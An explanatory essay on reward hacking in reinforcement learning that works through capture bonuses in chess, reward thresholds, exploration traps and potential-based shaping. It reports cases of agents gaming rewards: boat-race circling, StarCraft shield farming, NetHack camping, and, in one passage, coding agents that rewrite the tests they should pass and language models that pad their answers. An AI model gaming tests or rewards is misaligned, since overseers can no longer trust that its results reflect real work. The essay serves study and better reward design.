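# When game-playing agents learn to collect capture rewards instead of winning

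## The problem: paying an agent for captures

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives numerical rewards, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more of them. In a game the natural reward is the result, but that comes only at the end, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way for capturing a piece, destroying a unit or seizing territory. Sutton and Barto (2018) warn against this in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field. They write that a chess program should earn reward only for winning, and not for subgoals such as taking pieces or controlling the centre, because otherwise it might find a way to take pieces "even at the cost of losing the game".

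The example is hypothetical, and Sutton and Barto describe no program that played this way and report no experiment. They use it to illustrate a general rule that the reward should express what the designer wants and leave open how to get it. A designer who knows that material matters in chess can still use that knowledge. They advise putting it into the program's starting policy or its starting estimates of how good each position is. Explaining why that is safer than putting it into the reward requires a few definitions.

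### Agent, policy, reward and return

The agent is the program that chooses the moves. Its environment is the board, the rules and the opponent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook chapter with the chess example, also places the reward calculation outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing a move in each position. It usually assigns a probability to each legal move. In one position, for example, the agent might take a pawn with its queen 10% of the time and retreat the queen 5% of the time. After each move the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. For chess the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end of the game. This is called the result reward, or sparse reward.

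The return is the sum of the rewards in one game:

G = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + … + R_T

where T is the last step. Many designers also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward according to how far off it lies:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for winning on the agent's fortieth move adds 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68, to the return counted from the first move. A reward for a capture on the first move would count in full. Discounting therefore gives captures slightly more weight relative to a win, because they come before checkmate.

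The agent tries to maximize its return, the total reward over the whole game, so the next reward matters only as part of that total. An agent rewarded only for the result will give up its queen if doing so wins more often. Once captures also earn rewards, these are added to the same total as the reward for the result, and the agent has no separate record that winning was the point of the game.

The agent starts with a nearly random policy and learns by playing games. In the simplest methods, moves made in games with a high return become slightly more probable, and moves made in games with a low return become slightly less probable. After a forty-move win, all forty moves become more probable, including the blunders. Over many thousands of games, though, blunders turn up more often in losses than in wins, so their probability falls. Other methods add a value function, which estimates the return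 still to come from each position, and shift the policy towards moves that lead to positions with higher estimates. Both kinds of method learn only from reward, with no separate check on whether a move was good chess.

Now suppose the designer adds a capture bonus of 0.1 for each piece taken. The agent's queen takes a defended pawn, and the opponent takes the queen. The agent has earned 0.1. It pays for the lost queen only later and indirectly, if the game goes badly and if learning traces the defeat back to that exchange. (A reward on the material balance, meaning the agent's pieces minus the opponent's, would at least register the loss at once.)

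Knowledge in the value function behaves differently. Sutton and Barto write the estimate for a position s as

v̂(s, w) = w·x(s) + v₀(s)

Here x(s) is a list of numbers that describe the position, w is a list of weights that the agent learns, and v₀ is the designer's guess, for instance that an extra rook is worth a lot. With all the weights at zero, the estimate equals the guess. The agent then adjusts the weights as it plays, and if a certain kind of position with an extra rook keeps ending in defeat, the learned part can lower the estimate. A capture bonus doesn't adjust in this way, and the agent keeps collecting it in lost games as well as won ones, however many it plays. The method isn't guaranteed to speed up learning, as the researchers admit, but experience can correct a wrong guess in the value function.

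### Why designers pay for captures anyway

A beginner that moves at random seldom wins at chess. Labelle, in *Statistics on random chess games*, simulated 29.28 billion games in which both sides chose uniformly among their legal moves. About 15.5% ended in checkmate, so each side won roughly one game in thirteen. Even people who write chess programs can underestimate how often random play wins. When xr_a_y (2019) asked about the win rate in *Random mover win rate*, a thread on a chess-programming forum, one reply guessed that perhaps 95% of such games would be draws. Another gave a figure of 84.7%, close to Labelle's result.

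So an agent that learns by self-play sees some wins from the start. Each win is weak evidence, since it gives the agent only one number for a whole game. Wins would be even rarer against an opponent that can defend. Labelle's simulation does not cover that case, but a player moving at random has little chance of mating an opponent who sees the threat.

Captures, by contrast, are common. In Labelle's simulation, 66% of the games ended because too few pieces remained for either side to checkmate, in positions such as king against king or king and bishop against king. A game starts with 32 pieces, so reaching such a position takes about thirty captures, or about fifteen by each side. An agent rewarded only for the result would get 0 for the entire game, while one with a capture bonus would be rewarded about fifteen times.

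A reward only for winning is much harder to learn from in some games than in chess. One example is NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game discussed in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. Agents do this so rarely that they can't learn from a reward for it alone, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going down a level. Without such intermediate rewards, Sutton and Barto write, an agent may wander aimlessly for long periods, which Marvin Minsky named the "plateau problem" in 1961. They add that in practice designers use trial and error, and if learning is too slow, they try a reward that comes more often.

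Captures are an attractive candidate for a reward because they usually go with winning. In ordinary chess, the side that has captured more is ahead most of the time.

The textbook that gives this warning also offers a more principled case for rewarding captures. Sutton and Barto report that when an agent has limited computing power, information and time to learn, it can sometimes end up closer to its designer's goal by pursuing a different one. For example, people cannot assess nutritional value directly, so evolution gave them a reward for certain tastes instead. A chess beginner who cannot yet tell a winning position from a losing one might be in a similar situation, with captures standing in for winning.

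They also recommend shaping, a technique from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by rewarding easy steps at first and changing the reward as the animal improved. A designer could do the same by rewarding captures early in training and withdrawing that reward later. Dharna and colleagues use the word more loosely, in a sense that is more useful for games. They define a shaping reward as any extra reward during play that is used to speed up learning, whether or not the designer ever withdraws it. A capture bonus is one kind. Another is potential-based shaping, in which the extra rewards cancel out over a whole game.

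### Reward hacking

Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents at the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge, a competition at a machine-learning conference, learned to camp on the early levels, killing monsters over and over instead of going deeper. This behavior resulted from a score that rewarded kills, not from a malfunction.

This is reward hacking, or specification gaming, in which an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. The term is now used well beyond games. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, applies it to language models that pad their answers because longer ones score higher, and to coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass.

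That definition leans on the word "unintended", and two attempts to make it exact give different answers about captures. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, here the result, with a proxy, here the result plus the bonus. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the true reward ranks one way and the proxy ranks the other way. Take two invented chess policies that never draw:

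| Policy | Games won | Captures per game | Average return, result only | Average return with 0.1 per capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Greedy | 55% | 9 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The greedy policy earns more reward than the careful one but wins less often, so this bonus is hackable, meaning that a change in policy could raise the return with the bonus included and make play worse. Nearly all proxy rewards are hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies (including those that choose partly at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equal. A hackable bonus won't necessarily lead training to such a change, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative.

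*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from how designers choose proxies. A designer pictures some ordinary way of behaving, the base policy, and picks a reward that correlates with the true goal under that behaviour. Hacking has occurred if optimizing the proxy earns the agent less true reward than the base policy got. The idea suits captures well because they correlate with winning in the games people normally play, and the correlation may break once an agent starts pursuing captures for their own sake. The formal version is less suited to chess because it measures the correlation move by move, and the reward for the result is zero on every move but the last. One would have to compare totals over whole games instead.

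The judgment also depends heavily on the base policy the agent is compared with. Almost any trained agent looks fine compared with a random mover, but the same agent might count as a case of reward hacking when compared with a decent club player.

### Losing, stalling, and winning too seldom

"The agent learned to capture instead of winning" can describe quite different failures, and the evidence for one is not evidence for another.

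Sutton and Barto warn about an agent that collects capture rewards but loses the game. This behavior benefits the agent only if a lost game with many captures brings a higher return than the wins it can achieve, so the capture bonus has to be large enough relative to the reward for the game's result. An observer would see the reward from captures rise while the win rate falls.

An agent can also postpone a win. If capture rewards stop when the game ends, an agent that could checkmate on its next move earns more by taking the remaining pawns first. Chess limits this because the opponent has only fifteen pieces other than the king, but there is no such limit when the source of the reward comes back. Dharna and colleagues print an account by Mikayel Samvelyan of agents in StarCraft II, a war game, that earned reward for damaging enemy units. Some of those units had shields that regrew. Where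 the agents could have destroyed the units, they repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again. Unlike the chess example, this really happened, but it is evidence of stalling rather than losing, since Samvelyan gives no figures on how many fights the agents went on to lose. Win rate alone can miss stalling entirely, because the agent may still win in the end, so game length is a better measure of it.

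The remaining possibility, and the least visible, is that an agent may try to win, and often succeed, yet win less often than it could because the bonus tips close decisions towards a capture when a quiet move had better chances. The greedy policy in the table is an example. At 0.1 per capture, a lost game always earns less reward than a won one, since a defeat with fifteen captures scores 0.5 and a win with no captures scores 1. But an agent can still earn more on average by winning 55% of its games instead of 60%, if it makes enough extra captures.

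Nobody watching such an agent would notice anything odd, and a mediocre win rate has many other possible causes. The agent may have trained too briefly, or it may have settled in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a very different one would earn more. Laidlaw and colleagues would not necessarily call a mediocre result reward hacking, and that seems right. Showing that the bonus caused the shortfall requires training a second agent without it and comparing the two. The second agent may do worse, because it learns only from the result of the game, which gives it little information, and it may never reach 55%.

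## When a lost game pays more than a won one

Suppose a chess agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, plus a bonus of c for each point of material it captures. A pawn is worth the usual 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. There is no penalty for losing pieces, and for now rewards are not discounted.

The agent might win quickly after taking a single knight, or lose a long game in which it takes 30 points. The win returns 1 + 3c and the loss returns −1 + 30c. The loss pays more if

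−1 + 30c > 1 + 3c

which means 27c > 2, or c > 2/27, about 0.074.

| Bonus per point (c) | Quick win, 3 points taken | Long loss, 30 points taken |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | −0.70 |
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.50 |
| 0.074 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 0.10 | 1.30 | 2.00 |

If a chess agent earns 1 for winning and 0.1 for capturing a pawn, with other captures rewarded in proportion to the pieces' point values, capturing a queen earns 0.9. The opponent starts with 39 points of material, so capturing all of it earns 3.9, nearly four times the reward for winning.

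For any other scheme, let W and L be the rewards for winning and losing, and let m_W and m_L be the material the agent takes in the won game and the lost game. The loss pays more when

c > (W − L) / (m_L − m_W)

provided the lost game has more captures. Only the difference between W and L matters. A designer who pays 0 for a loss instead of −1 halves that difference, and the threshold in the example drops to 1/27, about 0.037. Draws have the same lower threshold under the original scheme, since a draw is only 1 short of a win. As the bonus grows, the agent therefore has reason to swap quick wins for draws rich in captures well before it has reason to swap them for losses.

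The agent still earns the most reward by capturing everything and then winning. The inequality matters when the agent can't do both, either because the opponent is good enough to punish the captures or because the agent has learned to take pieces but not yet to give checkmate.

### How small the bonus has to be

The worst pair of games for the designer is a win with no captures at all and a loss in which the agent has taken the opponent's whole army. That army is worth 39 points, so if c stays below 2/39, about 0.051, no loss can out-earn any win. (This is very slightly too strict, because an opponent with a bare king can't give checkmate. It needs at least a pawn, so a lost game stops at 38.)

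Promotion can raise the maximum capture total from 39 points to 103. This happens if all eight enemy pawns become queens before the agent takes them, since the original pieces are worth 31 points and the new queens 72. The bound then falls to 2/103, about 0.019. A sensible opponent wouldn't allow such a game, but agents early in training don't face opponents that good. A designer could also award only 1 point for capturing a queen that used to be a pawn, which would keep the maximum at 39.

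Below either bound, an agent may still trade winning chances for captures, like the greedy policy described earlier, because the bounds only compare one finished game with another. If there are no draws, a policy that wins with probability p has an average result of 2p − 1, so each percentage point of winning chance adds 0.02. At c = 0.01, ten extra points of material add 0.1 to the reward, as much as five percentage points of winning chance.

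In general, the agent will give up as much as

c × (extra points taken) / 2

in winning probability. Since it can't take more than 39 extra points (leaving promotion aside), an agent that truly maximizes its return never ends up more than 39c/2 below the best win rate available to it. At c = 0.001 that is about two percentage points. At 0.01 it is 19.5, and at 2/39 it is the full hundred, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. These are worst cases, and strong play usually captures plenty anyway, so the real cost should be lower. But a bonus small enough to keep every loss below every win may still be much too large for good chess.

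### How losing becomes a local optimum

If c is 0.05, just under the limit of 2/39, every win gives more reward than every loss, but an agent can still learn to lose.

Give it two plans. It can attack the enemy king, which wins the game if it works and loses it otherwise. Or it can grab pieces, which always loses but brings in 20 more points than the attack does. The 20 points earn exactly 1, so grabbing returns −1 + 1 = 0, leaving out any material the two plans have in common. If the attack succeeds with probability q, it returns

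q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1

and this is above 0 only if q is more than one half.

A beginner's attacks mostly fail. With a success rate of q = 0.2, they return −0.6 on average, so the agent learns to grab more often, which is the right choice on the evidence so far. Without the capture bonus, grabbing would return −1, and attacking would be better at any success rate above zero.

The mistake becomes permanent because the agent gets too little practice at attacking. If it attacks in a share x of games and succeeds in a share q of those, its average return is x(2q − 1). When x is near zero and q is below one half, attacking slightly more often lowers the return, and getting slightly better at attacking barely changes it, because the effect is proportional to x. No small change helps, so grabbing is a local optimum with a return of 0, although an agent that attacked in every game and succeeded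 80% of the time would earn 0.6.

In a made-up example, every hundred attacks raise q by one percentage point, so raising it from 0.2 to 0.5 takes 3,000 attacks. The agent attacks in half its games at first, but this share halves every 1,000 games as it learns to grab instead. The attacks then add up to about 720, however long the training goes on, and q stalls near 0.27.

To escape, the agent would have to explore, which means continuing to try moves that look worse from its experience so far. One lucky attack isn't enough, because the average over all attacks is still negative. At the invented rates, the agent needs about 2,300 more attacks, each earning about 0.23 less than grabbing would. Occasional random moves won't produce that many. If an attack needs five particular moves in a row and the agent now plays each with a probability of 5%, it will complete the sequence about once in 3.2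 million tries.

Exploration is more likely to succeed if the agent commits to a plan for a whole game, or if training starts some games from positions where the attack is already under way. Lowering the bonus can also help, but only if the agent still attacks sometimes. In this example, attacking becomes worthwhile at a success rate of 10c, so an agent stuck at q = 0.27 would begin to favour the attack once c fell below 0.027.

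In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe a similar problem caused by a penalty rather than a bonus. If the penalty for collisions is too large, a self-driving car may correctly learn that its driving isn't yet safe enough and get stuck in a policy of not moving. They suggest starting from a good policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. For the chess agent, the equivalent would be a capture bonus that shrinks to zero.

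*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similar behavior in language models trained by reinforcement learning. In a small grid-based boat race, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters shuffled back and forth on a single arrow tile, which gave a reward for movement in the right direction, instead of completing laps. Their reward settled at about 22. Their hidden score for the intended task ended near 0, whereas completing laps would have earned about 50. The researchers call this an exploration failure, but "qualitatively different" from that of ordinary reinforcement learning agents, so it only loosely supports the chess derivation.

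### Discounting, endless bonuses, bait and lost pieces

So far, every reward has counted in full, no matter when it came. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, a result 200 moves away is worth 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, of its full value. If a win and a loss are both 200 moves away but the agent can make the captures now, the gap between winning and losing falls from 2 to 0.27, and the threshold for the two example games drops from 0.074 to about 0.01.

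Discounting can sometimes favour the win instead. If the win is only 30 moves away, it keeps 0.74 of its value, while the 30 points from a 200-move loss, captured at a steady rate, shrink to about 13. This raises the threshold slightly, to 0.085. Discounting also limits stalling. An agent that can give checkmate now, or take a pawn now and give checkmate next move, compares 1 with c + 0.99. It takes the pawn only if c is above 0.01, whereas without discounting any positive bonus would be enough.

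Everything above also assumes that the captures run out. In shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, a captured piece can return to the board on its captor's side, so captures are unlimited. A repeatable bonus is one that the agent can collect without limit in a single game, and no positive c is safe with one. After capturing 2/c pawns, which is 200 at c = 0.01, the agent has made up the difference between a loss and a win. It doesn't even have to lose, because it can earn more by prolonging the game.

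Discounting makes the total finite but not necessarily small. A reward of c on every move forever is worth c/(1 − γ), or 100c at γ = 0.99, so a bonus of 0.01 per move is worth as much as an immediate win worth 1. A move limit also bounds the total, as does a cap on the total bonus per game. If the cap is lower than W − L, no loss can yield more reward than a win.

The effect of a capture bonus also depends on the opponent. A weak player usually leaves a piece unprotected by mistake, and taking it helps the agent win. A strong player may leave it as bait. Taking a rook adds 5c to the agent's reward, while lowering its winning chance by d reduces its expected reward by 2d, so the agent takes the rook whenever d is below 2.5c. At c = 0.05, it will accept a drop of up to 12.5 percentage points for a rook and 22.5 for a queen. In self-play, the opponent gets better at setting such traps as training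 goes on, so a bonus that did no harm early could later cause the agent to lose games.

The example also rewards the agent for pieces it captures without penalizing it for pieces it loses, so every exchange adds to its return. If two copies of the agent play each other and trade queens, each earns 9c, regardless of which side the trade helps on the board. The surest way for them to raise their joint return is to trade everything.

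A bonus on the material balance removes this incentive, since an even trade adds no reward. It also handles the usual kind of bad loss. If the agent takes 30 points and loses 36, its balance is −6, so the bonus lowers its reward for the defeat further. In the extreme case, however, the bound on c is tighter. A lost game can end with a balance near +39 and a won game with one near −39, so the difference is up to 78 points and c must stay below 2/78, about 0.026. The bonus also penalizes the agent's own sacrifices. At c = 0.05, giving up the queen for an attack immediately lowers the reward by 0.45, so the attack must raise the winning chance by more than 22.5 percentage points before the agent will play it.

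### Comparing returns before training

A designer can test the reward without training an agent by writing down a quick win with few captures and a long loss with many, then adding up the rewards for each. If the loss has the higher total, the reward is wrong, and no improvement in the learning method will fix it.

Knox and colleagues recommend this comparison for reward design generally. The designer takes two courses of events that people would clearly rank one way and checks whether the preferred one gets the higher return. They tried this on published work on self-driving cars, where nine of the ten papers they studied in detail allowed the calculation. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which the car stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return.

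Passing that test is not enough, as the attack on the king shows. A harder test compares a certain outcome with a gamble. If outcome A is worse than B and B is worse than C, there is some probability p of getting C rather than A at which the gamble is worth exactly as much as B:

G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

where G is the return. Take the chess scheme at c = 0.05, with the long loss as the certain outcome B, at 0.50. Let the gamble be an attack that ends either in the quick win, at 1.15, or in an equally quick loss with 3 points taken, at −0.85. Then p = 1.35/2 = 0.675. The agent will prefer a certain defeat to an attack that wins two games in three, which no designer who wanted wins would accept. Yet the comparison between the win and the loss, 1.15 against 0.50, gave no sign of trouble.

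The two driving rewards that had ranked the crash correctly failed this version of the test. By the researchers' rough estimate, a car that drove only as safely as a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would score better by driving than by staying parked under all nine rewards. The researchers note that this standard is unfair to one of the nine, which came from work on a racing video game.

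They calculated returns without discounting, which is the standard way to state a task that ends, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. For a capture bonus, it's worth calculating both, because the undiscounted return shows what the designer has asked for and the discounted return shows what the agent will learn to maximize.

The usual alternative is trial and error, in which designers train an agent, adjust the reward if they dislike what the agent does, and train it again. All eight groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. The researchers suspect that the final training run is often longer than the trial runs. A capture bonus could therefore work in a short trial against weak opponents but fail later, when the opponents have learned to use bait.

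Comparing only two games is a weak test of a reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for comparing more outcomes, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It measures, from −1 to 1, how well a person's rankings of pairs of outcomes agree with the rankings given by the reward. If there are no ties, the score is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs.

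Suppose the chess agent can win with 3 or 25 points captured or lose with 5 or 30, and each win is compared with each loss. At c = 0.1, the bonus ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. At c = 0.05, it ranks all four correctly and scores 1. But the method also allows comparisons between mixtures of outcomes. Suppose the designer adds a comparison between a policy that attacks and wins 40% of the time and one that always ends in the long loss. At c = 0.05, the first policy has an expected reward of −0.05 and the second 0.50, so the bonus ranks this pair wrongly and the score falls to 0.6. The designer therefore has to include some mixtures, preferably ones in which the agent plays as badly as it will at the start of training.

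There is limited evidence on whether such a score helps designers in practice. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simple landing game. Everyone saw the returns for 15 pairs of recorded landings that an expert had ranked, and could check by eye whether the weights agreed with the expert. Six participants also saw the score. Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small and the uncertainty is large (standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points), but the result suggests that seeing the returns and the expert's rankings isn't enough to get the weights right. Participants who saw the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

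### What the formal definitions catch and miss

Skalse and colleagues call a reward hackable if it can reverse the true ranking of two policies. By this definition, every positive capture bonus in chess is hackable, however small. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores -1, and capturing a pawn earns a bonus of c. In some position, one policy gives checkmate at once. Another takes a spare pawn first and then gives checkmate, but with a tiny probability e it resigns instead. The second policy's average result is lower by 2e and its bonus is higher by c, so it earns more total reward than the better policy whenever e is less than c/2. With a small bonus, the difference in results is too small to worry a designer.

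If, however, the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is a smallest difference in win rate between any two that differ, and a small enough bonus can't reverse it. Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result, that a finite list always allows some unhackable proxy that is more than a copy of the true reward. Whether a natural simplification is such a proxy depends on how much each outcome is really worth. In their example, a robot cleans rooms that are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and a proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe. If the last room is worth 3, the proxy fails, because it ranks cleaning the two less valuable rooms above cleaning the most valuable one alone. A chess bonus that is the same for every piece has a severe form of this fault, because it rewards capturing two pawns more than capturing a queen.

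*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to the result for finite lists. The result fails if the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy is expected to take each action in each position, all lie on a single line. The paper treats this as a minor oversight that does not change the broader conclusions.

Their main contribution concerns agents that plan with a learned model of how the game works. Such a model is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real game, and they show that this is essentially unavoidable when the agent has a large range of policies. Even the guarantee for finite lists no longer holds here. An agent rewarded only for winning could therefore still prefer a losing plan because its model overrates it, and an observer might wrongly blame the reward. Chess programs that are given the exact rules don't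 have this problem.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a form of Laidlaw and colleagues' less strict definition that depends only on the policy that is optimal for the proxy. This excludes the harmless pair with the spare pawn, but also the agent that never learned to attack. At c = 0.05 and with attacks that can reach 80% success, the optimal policy for the proxy is to attack and win, so the reward passes even though the agent trained on it may lose every game. For a capture bonus, a definition based on optimal policies must be combined with an account of what the agent will actually learn.

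### Do more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more?

A better learner might escape the trap, but it might also find faults in the reward that a weaker one would miss. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reported an early systematic test. Skalse and colleagues call it the first peer-reviewed work they know of that focuses specifically on reward hacking.

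The study used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies up a river and shoots enemies. The researchers built nine faulty proxy rewards for these tasks. Some weighted the right factors incorrectly, some measured the wrong thing, and one covered only part of the road. The researchers trained agents on each proxy, mainly varying the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the agents on the true reward.

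With larger networks, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of these, the fall came with a sudden change in behaviour. In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average journey, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to let cars merge onto the highway with little disruption. Larger ones kept the few merging cars stopped on the ramp indefinitely so that the many cars already on the highway could keep moving fast.

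The other four proxies, including both Riverraid ones, did no such harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, survived longer, and collected more points for passing checkpoints. Some agents did find a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running. Dharna and colleagues would count this as a flaw in the environment rather than in the reward, and the remedy is to repair the simulator. Repairing the game would not fix a capture bonus that rewards losing, because that flaw is in the reward.

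Pan and colleagues used training time, as well as network size, as a measure of ability. When they trained agents for longer on the other Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, true and proxy reward rose together at first, but further training then lowered the true reward. They also found that proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including ones where hacking occurred, but that the correlation was lower in trained agents than in agents less than 1% of the way through training. So if a designer watches beginners play and sees that the side with more captures usually wins, they are measuring the correlation at the stage when it is likely to be strongest.

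None of the nine proxies rewarded captures in a game that the agent could win or lose. The researchers also made the proxies faulty on purpose, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary reward designs fail. The agents were also small by later standards. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found the opposite trend. Nearly all the models did well on the tests they could see, and the stronger models' scores dropped less on hidden tests of the same program, although even the strongest scored somewhat lower on them.

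The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The coding models' broad training helps them work out what the tests are for, and stronger models are better at this. An agent that learns chess from rewards alone lacks that training, so greater ability only makes it better at finding whatever earns reward.

In chess, greater ability may or may not resolve the conflict between capturing and winning. Against an opponent of fixed strength, a sufficiently able agent would capture everything and then win, because that earns the most reward, and the only harm would be longer games. In self-play the opponent improves at the same rate, so capturing and winning can stay in conflict however strong both sides become. If the agent can earn the bonus repeatedly, greater ability may only make it better at keeping the game from ending.

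## Soccer, bicycle and boat-race agents, and the rule that stops circling

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On every lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

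Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a small puzzle. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each step along the row loses 1 point, and the step into the goal earns 100. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 points for each step along the row toward the goal. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so going forward and back again earns 1. The direct route earns 106 points, but an agent can raise its total without limit by repeating this detour. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the detour loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus.

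The bicycle case is well documented because the people who designed the reward described the behaviour and explained its cause. Their explanation implies a fix, which is to penalise riding away from the goal, and they report in their abstract that the bicycle eventually reached the goal. Later retellings are less precise. For example, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the agent as riding in "small circles", although the loop was at least 40 metres across.

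The soccer case is much harder to check. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes a soccer-playing robot that earned reward for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate rapidly. The story goes back to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell (the one covered in Klassen's slides), who attributed it to David Andre and Astro Teller.

In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) describe producing a team of simulated players for the 1998 RoboCup competition, and they don't mention a vibrating player. They used genetic programming, which scores a population of programs, keeps the better ones and recombines them, rather than reinforcement learning. Their score included a reward for kicking the ball. In a longer version of the paper, they say that a kick counted only if the player saw the ball roll a minimum distance, just out of kicking range. A player jittering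 against the ball would have earned nothing under that rule. Andre and Teller never say that the rule replaced an earlier one, so it may not have been a fix for that behavior.

They also limited the rewards for goals and kicking. Lower scores were better, and a win scored 10, a draw 30 and a loss 40. Each goal took off one point, up to ten, and kicking could change a player's score by at most a hundredth of a point. The narrowest win therefore came to about 9 and the best possible draw to about 20, and kicking could not make up the difference. Draws and losses were less clearly separated, since a loss with ten goals came to about 30, the same as a goalless draw. At the competition, the team won one game, drew one and lost one, and 17 teams finished above it.

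The best-known case is a boat-racing agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained it on CoastRunners, a game in which people usually try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The agent's reward was the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the route and not from progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

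This report is first-hand but brief. Clark and Amodei don't name the learning algorithm or say how many runs they made. They suggest several remedies, including imitating human players, collecting human feedback on the agent's races, and inferring a reward from many similar games, but they don't report testing any of them on CoastRunners.

Randløv and Alstrøm wanted the cyclist to reach a goal and added a reward to help it get there. In CoastRunners the score was the whole reward, so the boat that circled in the lagoon was doing the task it was given, and it outscored the people who finished the race. This difference matters for the repair. None of the three cases shows an agent capturing pieces and losing a board game. The cyclist and the boat failed to finish, and nobody recorded how the soccer team with the vibrating player did in its matches.

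### Paying for the change in a score

Charging the cyclist for riding away is an instance of a general rule that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in 1999. The designer gives every position s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the position looks. When the agent moves from s to a new position s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. For the cyclist, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. For the soccer player, it could be some fixed amount while the player has the ball and zero otherwise, so that each touch pays and each loss of contact costs about as much.

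The extra rewards cancel over a whole game. Call the starting position s₀ and the later ones s₁, s₂ and so on. Counted from the start of the game, the first three extra rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). After T steps, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero once the game has ended, this is −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose the starting position, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this with potential energy in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another doesn't depend on the route. They also cover tasks that never end, where γᵀΦ(s_T) approaches zero as T grows, as long as γ is below 1 and the potential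 is bounded.

The individual extra rewards can look wrong even though their total is right. Suppose a cyclist stands still 100 metres from the goal, where the potential is −100, and γ = 0.99. Each step gives it a reward of 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1, apparently for doing nothing. If it stands there forever, the discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A cyclist that rides to the goal, where the potential is zero, also collects exactly 100 in extra rewards, whatever its route and however long it takes, and it gets the reward for arriving as well.

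### The theorem and its converse

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a potential-based shaping reward does not change which policies are optimal. As Klassen presents it, the theorem covers tasks with finitely many positions and actions. It requires either a discount factor below 1 or a task that is certain to end whatever the agent does, with no rewards after the end. Chess without discounting meets the second condition if the program automatically declares a draw when nothing has happened for long enough.

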